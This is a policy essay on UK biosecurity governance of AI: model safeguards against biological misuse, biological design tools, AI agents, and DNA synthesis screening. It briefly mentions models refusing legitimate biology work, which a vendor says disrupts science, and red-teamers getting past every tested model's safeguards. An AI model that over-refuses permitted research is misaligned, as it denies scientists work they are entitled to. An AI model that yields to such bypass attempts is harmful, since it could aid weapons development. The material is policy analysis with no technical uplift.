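During 2025, without waiting for the trial, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with heightened protections against biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute describes several layers of protection: training models to reason about safety before answering, monitoring conversations as they happen, and finding and fixing weaknesses quickly. When it tested two leading systems released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the protections on the first and more than seven hours on the second. They have got past the protections on every system they have tested, but a beginner would presumably take far longer.

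AISI got the access Rose said it needed, without a law to compel companies to give it. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems and tests safeguards in partnership with the top companies. The problem Rose raised about the PhD student has proved harder to solve. LatchBio, which sells software to biologists, complains in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when models refuse first, they disrupt legitimate work and make scientists trust AI less. The company has a commercial interest in models that answer, but Rose would have expected this complaint.

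In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists in five cases from using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Because the users were scientists, a credential check might have let them through, so Anthropic had to judge the work itself. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed if it had chosen not to act.

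SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 major developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Many of the permissive models were old or small, but among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even the most cautious refused less than half. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts in. The weakness of a voluntary system is that a person looking for help can go to whichever capable model has the weakest protections.

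### Biological tools without safeguards

Voluntary action has produced far fewer safeguards for biological tools than for frontier language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some frontier language models. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard. The share is 95% among the frontier language models and 1.4% among the rest.

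These percentages imply that about 17 of nearly 1,200 biological tools have a safeguard, and that perhaps one filters requests or results during use, as CLTR's first two examples would most naturally do. More often, developers adjust a model after its main training to make it safer, or leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and the downloadable version of ESM3, a protein model, were trained without certain viral sequences. Leaving them out makes a tool less useful to people who study those viruses for good reasons. Epoch AI also warns that users can easily undo some safeguards, so even a tool that has one may not be safe.

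Many of these tools may need no safeguard, so the low figure is less alarming than it looks. Epoch AI counted software for designing small drug molecules, for instance, as well as tools that predict how pathogens behave. It is more worrying that developers rarely check whether their tools need safeguards. Only 2.5% of the models have a documented risk assessment from before their release, and 60% of those are frontier language models. That leaves about a dozen biological tools whose developers reported even the kind of procedure that early DSIT guidelines could have asked for.

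One reason for the difference is who builds the models. The companies behind the leading chatbots have safety staff and lawyers, and they have reputations to protect. Most biological tools come from universities, often from small groups that move on to the next project after publishing. DSIT would have to persuade hundreds of such groups, most of them outside the UK.

The other reason is how developers release them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, quickly improve a filter and close an account. A scientist who posts a tool online can do none of this, because each user runs a separate copy. All three of CLTR's safeguards work best when the developer keeps control of the tool, and few developers do. Epoch AI found that 58% of the models come with openly available code for running them, while 3.8% are available only through an interface the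 developer controls.

Openness lets other scientists check a tool and improve it. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of earlier ones, and 58 of them derive from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. DSIT could therefore concentrate on the few groups whose models others build on, but it would have to reach them before they release those models.

### Chatbots that run biological tools

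CLTR's paper treats frontier models and biological tools as separate problems that need different measures. That was reasonable in March 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and running a biological tool required an expert. Agents have since connected the two. Lee and colleagues found that agents could already choose biological tools and start using them, and called for targeted tests of whether agents can also produce designs.

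The Frontier Model Forum says that, besides opening existing tools to less expert people, agents may help experts design things they could not have designed before. Testing the chatbot and the tool separately may not reveal either effect. The Forum also expects that non-experts may use agents to build or adapt small biological tools for a particular job. The developer of such a tool would be a chatbot user who has never heard of DSIT's guidelines, and no survey of published models would include the tool.

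This undermines part of CLTR's second recommendation. The Forum cites recent experiments suggesting that protections inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough when an agent operates them. It recommends putting protections in the model, the software that turns it into an agent, the biological tool and the computers they run on. For riskier work, that could mean limited access, extra authorisation, records of what the agent did and human review. This advice gives more work to the frontier AI companies that the Forum represents.

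Governments cannot easily supervise hundreds of university groups, but they can more easily supervise the few companies that control the best AI agents. For now, most people who want an agent to run a difficult biological tool will want one of the best, and the companies can monitor what their agents do with these tools even if the tools are free to download. This advantage may not last, because AISI estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

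### What the government has done

It is unclear whether DSIT has written the guidelines. UKRI's 2026 policy on research with potential for misuse covers some of the same issues for the projects UKRI funds.

It is also unclear whether AISI or UKRI has funded research on safeguards for biological tools in particular. AISI's public account of its safeguards work is about general-purpose models. AISI reports early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning harmful capabilities, without losing useful ones, by removing certain data before training. This finding could also apply to biological tools, though AISI says it does not yet know how precise or effective the method is in practice.

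Rose's reason for delaying regulation has therefore weakened more for frontier models than for biological tools. AISI has years of test results on frontier models, and the companies have shown that strong protections are possible, so a law could require other developers to match the best current practice. Biological tools have no comparable standard. If Parliament legislates before anyone has done the research CLTR asked for, it could require developers to assess the risks before release and to limit access to the most dangerous tools, but it would have little basis for requiring any particular safeguard built into the tools.

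## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A harmful design does nothing until somebody turns it into physical material, which laboratories often do by sending the sequence to a company that makes the DNA. Piers Millett thought this was the best step at which to intervene. The company can check an order without knowing which AI model, if any, helped the customer design it, so screening can work even though few biological tools have safeguards.

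*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an estimate by Kevin Esvelt of MIT that about 30,000 people already have the skills to assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. AI may add to that number, and screening makes it harder for all of them to buy the DNA they would need. Many major sellers already screen voluntarily, but experts cited in the paper estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened.

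### What sellers check

Sellers can make two checks. In sequence screening, software compares the order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews anything the software flags. In customer screening, the seller checks who placed the order, whether they have a legitimate reason for it, and whether they will use the material somewhere with suitable safety measures. If a vaccine laboratory orders part of a dangerous virus, for example, sequence screening should flag the order, and customer screening should then establish that it is legitimate.

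Rose told the Science and Technology Committee that DNA synthesis companies had no agreed standard for what counted as a sequence of concern, meaning one that screening should flag, or for what made a customer or a proposed use legitimate. One company might therefore refuse an order that another would fill. Companies also had no legal duty to screen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to follow a common set of principles, but membership is voluntary.

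The White House had published a definition the day before Rose spoke. It covered sequences that matched official lists of controlled pathogens and toxins, and the plan was to extend it by October 2026 to sequences known to make something toxic, infectious or more transmissible. Rose said screening for what a sequence does was still technically difficult.

### Guidance first, law last

In October 2023, CLTR ran a workshop on these problems for DSIT, with people from universities, government and companies. The report that followed in November recommended four stages, which Nelson and Rose summarise:

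1. The government publishes guidance that sets baseline standards for both checks and explains how to report a suspicious order.
2. It provides shared infrastructure, including databases for screening sequences and for recording suspicious orders.
3. It encourages work to identify best practice, through performance standards for screening tools, sets of test sequences, and red-teaming exercises that try to get past the checks.
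4. It makes screening a legal requirement and offers financial incentives to help companies comply.

The stages come in this order because a law depends on what the earlier ones produce. A company can't tell whether it is complying until somebody has defined "sequence of concern". Without shared databases, each small seller would have to build or buy its own. Without agreed tests, an inspector could confirm that a company used screening software but not that it detected sequences of concern.

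The early stages could become a reason to put off the last one. Hovde and colleagues suggest that a law could speed up the preparation. Nearly all the DNA companies and scientists they interviewed said that the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counted as good enough. A clear legal requirement would settle that and give the makers of screening tools a reason to invest. Parliament could get some of both benefits by passing a law that takes effect later, once officials have finished the standards.

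Rose was much more willing to support a law requiring DNA screening than one on AI models. She gave the committee two reasons, both of which had often come up in CLTR's conversations with DNA companies. Screening costs money, so a law would remove the advantage of companies that skip it. It would also make it less awkward for sellers to ask customers who they are and why they want the DNA, because sellers could say that the law requires it.

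Companies that already screen orders would benefit from a law that made their competitors pay for screening too, so they have a financial stake in supporting it. But their support also shows that the law would extend an existing practice to companies that had not adopted it, whereas a law on AI safeguards in 2024 would have had to require practices that developers had barely begun to work out.

Rose also co-wrote *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Applied Biosafety* of what governments still had to decide. It sorts the questions into five groups: how to screen customers, how to screen sequences, how national rules interact with global ones, how screening affects the market, and what to do about benchtop machines. These machines let a laboratory make its own DNA, so no seller sees each sequence. The review found many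 recommendations on screening customers and sequences, fewer on global coverage and commercial effects, and little discussion of benchtop machines.

### The UK guidance of October 2024

In March 2024, the government was "prioritising looking at the case" for screening within the UK, according to DSIT's *DNA* (2024), a written answer to Parliament. Seven months later, it completed the first of CLTR's stages with DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). The guidance applies to everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA or RNA in the UK, including the makers of benchtop machines.

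| Who | Checks on people | Checks on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Record the customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one further item, such as a publication history; ask for updates at least every 18 months | Screen orders of 50 nucleotides (genetic "letters") or longer; follow up on any sequence of concern |
| Makers of benchtop machines | Supply machines that can make sequences of concern only to verified users; keep track when a machine changes hands | Build screening into the machine |
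| Users | Be open about identity and purpose; report the transfer of a machine | Notify the Home Office or obtain a licence where existing law requires it |

The guidance deals with two of the three gaps Rose described. It defines a sequence of concern as one known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and links this definition to four existing lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. It also sets out what sellers should ask customers for and how to report a suspicious order to the police. But it is voluntary, so the third gap remains. The existing legal duty to notify the Home Office falls on the buyer, and somebody planning an attack would presumably ignore it.

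DSIT's guidance on benchtop machines went further than the literature that Rose and her co-authors had reviewed might suggest. Some machines need chemicals that only the manufacturer sells. The guidance asks manufacturers to verify the people who buy these chemicals, even those who bought their machine before the guidance existed. This could cover some machines already in laboratories, which checks on new sales would miss.

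DSIT left much of the second and third stages to universities, companies and think tanks. CLTR had wanted the government to provide a screening database, but DSIT encouraged these groups to consider developing one, with strong protections against misuse. It also asked them for better screening methods, including ways to detect when a customer splits a worrying order among several sellers. No seller can detect this alone, because none can see the others' orders, so split orders are the strongest case for infrastructure run or supervised by the government.

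The guidance also asks sellers who follow it to say so on their websites, so that responsible customers can choose them. Millett wanted to draw public attention to companies that would supply dangerous DNA to anyone. However, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that the funder Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let an order through. These aims conflict under a voluntary scheme, because naming the companies that comply helps identify the ones that don't. A legal duty on every seller would reduce the conflict, at least within one country.

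### Is a law worth the cost?

Rose gave evidence to a House of Lords Science and Technology Committee inquiry that ended in January 2025 with the report *Don’t fail to scale*, which has a section on DNA sequence screening. Ministers kept the screening guidance voluntary. The UK government wrote in a 2025 document that wider access to synthetic DNA and RNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk".

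A small increase in risk can still justify a law if the possible harm is large enough and the law is cheap. A cost-benefit analysis of UK screening that CLTR published in December 2025 supports this argument. According to Hovde and colleagues, it followed the standard method for government appraisals and estimated that each £1 spent on compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits by lowering the chance of pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents. The analysis found that requiring screening of sequences longer than 50 base pairs would be good value under most reasonable assumptions.

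At that ratio, the benefits could be little more than a quarter of the estimate and still cover the costs. But the estimate depends on very small changes in probability. Suppose that screening cost £10 million a year and that a man-made pandemic would cost the country £500 billion. Screening would return £3.50 for every £1 if it reduced the annual chance of that pandemic by 0.007 percentage points, or about one in 14,000. These figures are invented, but any real calculation would also depend on a change too small to observe. The ratio is best read as a sign that screening doesn't have to prevent much to be worthwhile.

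The result also depends on what the law is compared with. Some sellers already screen and would continue without a law, so only the additional orders screened and any improvement in the checks should count as the law's effect. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) takes this approach, comparing voluntary guidance, screening as a condition of research funding, and compulsory screening across the EU. Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, commissioned the study.

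The strongest economic objection is the burden on small companies. Software is a minor part of that burden because several screening tools are free, including one from the organisation Millett runs, which he said it had built partly to remove cost as an excuse. Rose told the Lords that reviewing a flagged order is more expensive because somebody has to understand the biology. A large company can spread the cost of that expertise over many orders. Hovde and colleagues expect screening to be more cost-effective in the United States for this reason, which implies that a small British seller would pay more per order.

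Hovde and colleagues answer that small companies mostly make unusual or difficult DNA, for which screening is a relatively small share of the cost. These companies often already know their customers from working closely with them, and a law could accept light paperwork as proof. They can also pay another firm to do the screening. This is not a neutral estimate, because Hovde and colleagues argue for a US law and rely partly on interviews with the industry. But CLTR had anticipated the problem for small companies and included shared databases and financial incentives in its plan. Millett said that the UK had only a limited number of DNA companies, so helping the small ones should not cost much.

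### From guidance towards a law

CLTR presented its analysis to DSIT and the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel in January 2026. When asked in Parliament for the government's view of the analysis, Lord Vallance mentioned the presentation but did not say whether he accepted the findings. According to DSIT's *Genetics* (2026), he said the department had published voluntary guidance and was still monitoring its uptake and effectiveness.

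DSIT and RAND Europe ran a survey on how the guidance was working, with a separate version for users of synthetic DNA. In July 2026 the UK Government reported that it had surveyed uptake and would use the findings to update its approach, but it did not say how many companies were following the guidance. That figure matters because if nearly every British seller already screens, a law would mainly protect against one of them stopping or a new one never starting, whereas if many do not, the voluntary approach has failed.

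The government's position changed slightly in July. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 9 July a peer asked whether it was time for mandatory rules on synthetic DNA. The minister replied that the process would initially be voluntary but that the government was looking at what it could regulate. Five days later, the government promised to decide within 12 months whether to make the screening guidance statutory.

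Press reports in August made the plans sound firmer. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One of them said that amending existing laws was an option. Companies would then have to verify that their customers were legitimate and tell the authorities about warning signs, such as a request for a worrying sequence. A government spokesperson did not confirm a law, but said that "we are not standing still" and that the UK had been the second country to publish screening guidance.

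The government does not appear to have published a bill or a consultation since then. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, has decided to disband DSIT, so another department will have to take on the decision. The Cabinet Office did not mention a duty to screen when it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October. By December 2026 the UK had finished CLTR's first stage and was considering the fourth, while much of the work in between still depended on other organisations.

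### Orders placed abroad

A duty on British sellers might not change much by itself. Millett told the Lords that all the UK companies he knew of that made DNA or DNA-making machines were already discussing how to screen. He was more concerned that a British researcher could order from a company abroad, or that a malicious person in another country could avoid places with controls altogether. The Star also notes that UK rules can have only a limited effect without coordination with other major centres of DNA production.

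Rose replied that other countries often follow the UK and the US, so it helps if a few set an example. That is plausible, but an example gives foreign companies no commercial reason to start screening. Millett suggested stronger incentives. The UK could require researchers, perhaps as a condition of public funding, to buy only from companies that screen, wherever those companies are based. It could also require foreign companies that want to sell engineering biology products in the UK to show that they used screened DNA during development. For companies that never deal with the UK, he wanted an international standard, backed by bodies such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

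A funding condition would work well alongside a duty on sellers. The duty would cover a private buyer who orders from a British company, and the condition would cover a university scientist who orders from abroad. Neither would cover a private buyer who orders from abroad. To cover those orders, the UK would need to control imports or get more countries to require screening.

The US has more influence over foreign sellers because its market is so large. A policy issued on 5 November 2026, which takes effect in stages over 340 days, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers that check both customers and sequences (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*). The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, though NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone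 else?* notes that Congress could extend screening to them.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US conditions of this kind could spread screening around the world without a treaty, because sellers elsewhere want American customers. At the start of 2026, though, only one Chinese DNA company had declared that it complied with the earlier US framework. If the new policy persuades foreign sellers to screen every customer, they will screen British buyers too, whether or not Parliament has acted. But a UK government that relied on this would depend on American policy, which has been unsteady. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes how the White House promised in May 2025 to revise or replace the earlier framework within 90 days and missed the deadline.

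### Designs that match nothing known

Screening software mostly works by comparing ordered sequences with those of known threats. An AI biological tool might design something that behaves like a known threat but has a different enough sequence for the software to miss it. The UK definition adds to the problem because it ties sequences of concern to lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. The guidance therefore includes no instruction for sellers to stop a harmful design that matches nothing on the lists.

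One answer is to screen for what a sequence would do, as the US planned in 2024, but the difficulty Rose described makes this a long-term research project. That difficulty is also a reason to take CLTR's third stage seriously, since regular tests would show which screening tools were falling behind the design tools. One of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is for 90% of sellers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming exercises.

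Design tools could also mark their own output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A seller who found the mark would know that an AI model had designed the protein and could examine the order more closely. This works only if developers add the watermark and users can't remove it. Neither is likely for the many biological tools that people can download and alter, so the absence of a mark would not show that a sequence was safe.

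Customer screening is more robust to unfamiliar sequences, because buyers have to explain who they are and what they are doing whatever they order. It won't stop a qualified scientist with a convincing reason, and it gives the seller less information when nothing in the order looks unusual. But it makes anonymous purchases harder, and sellers can do it without waiting for better software.
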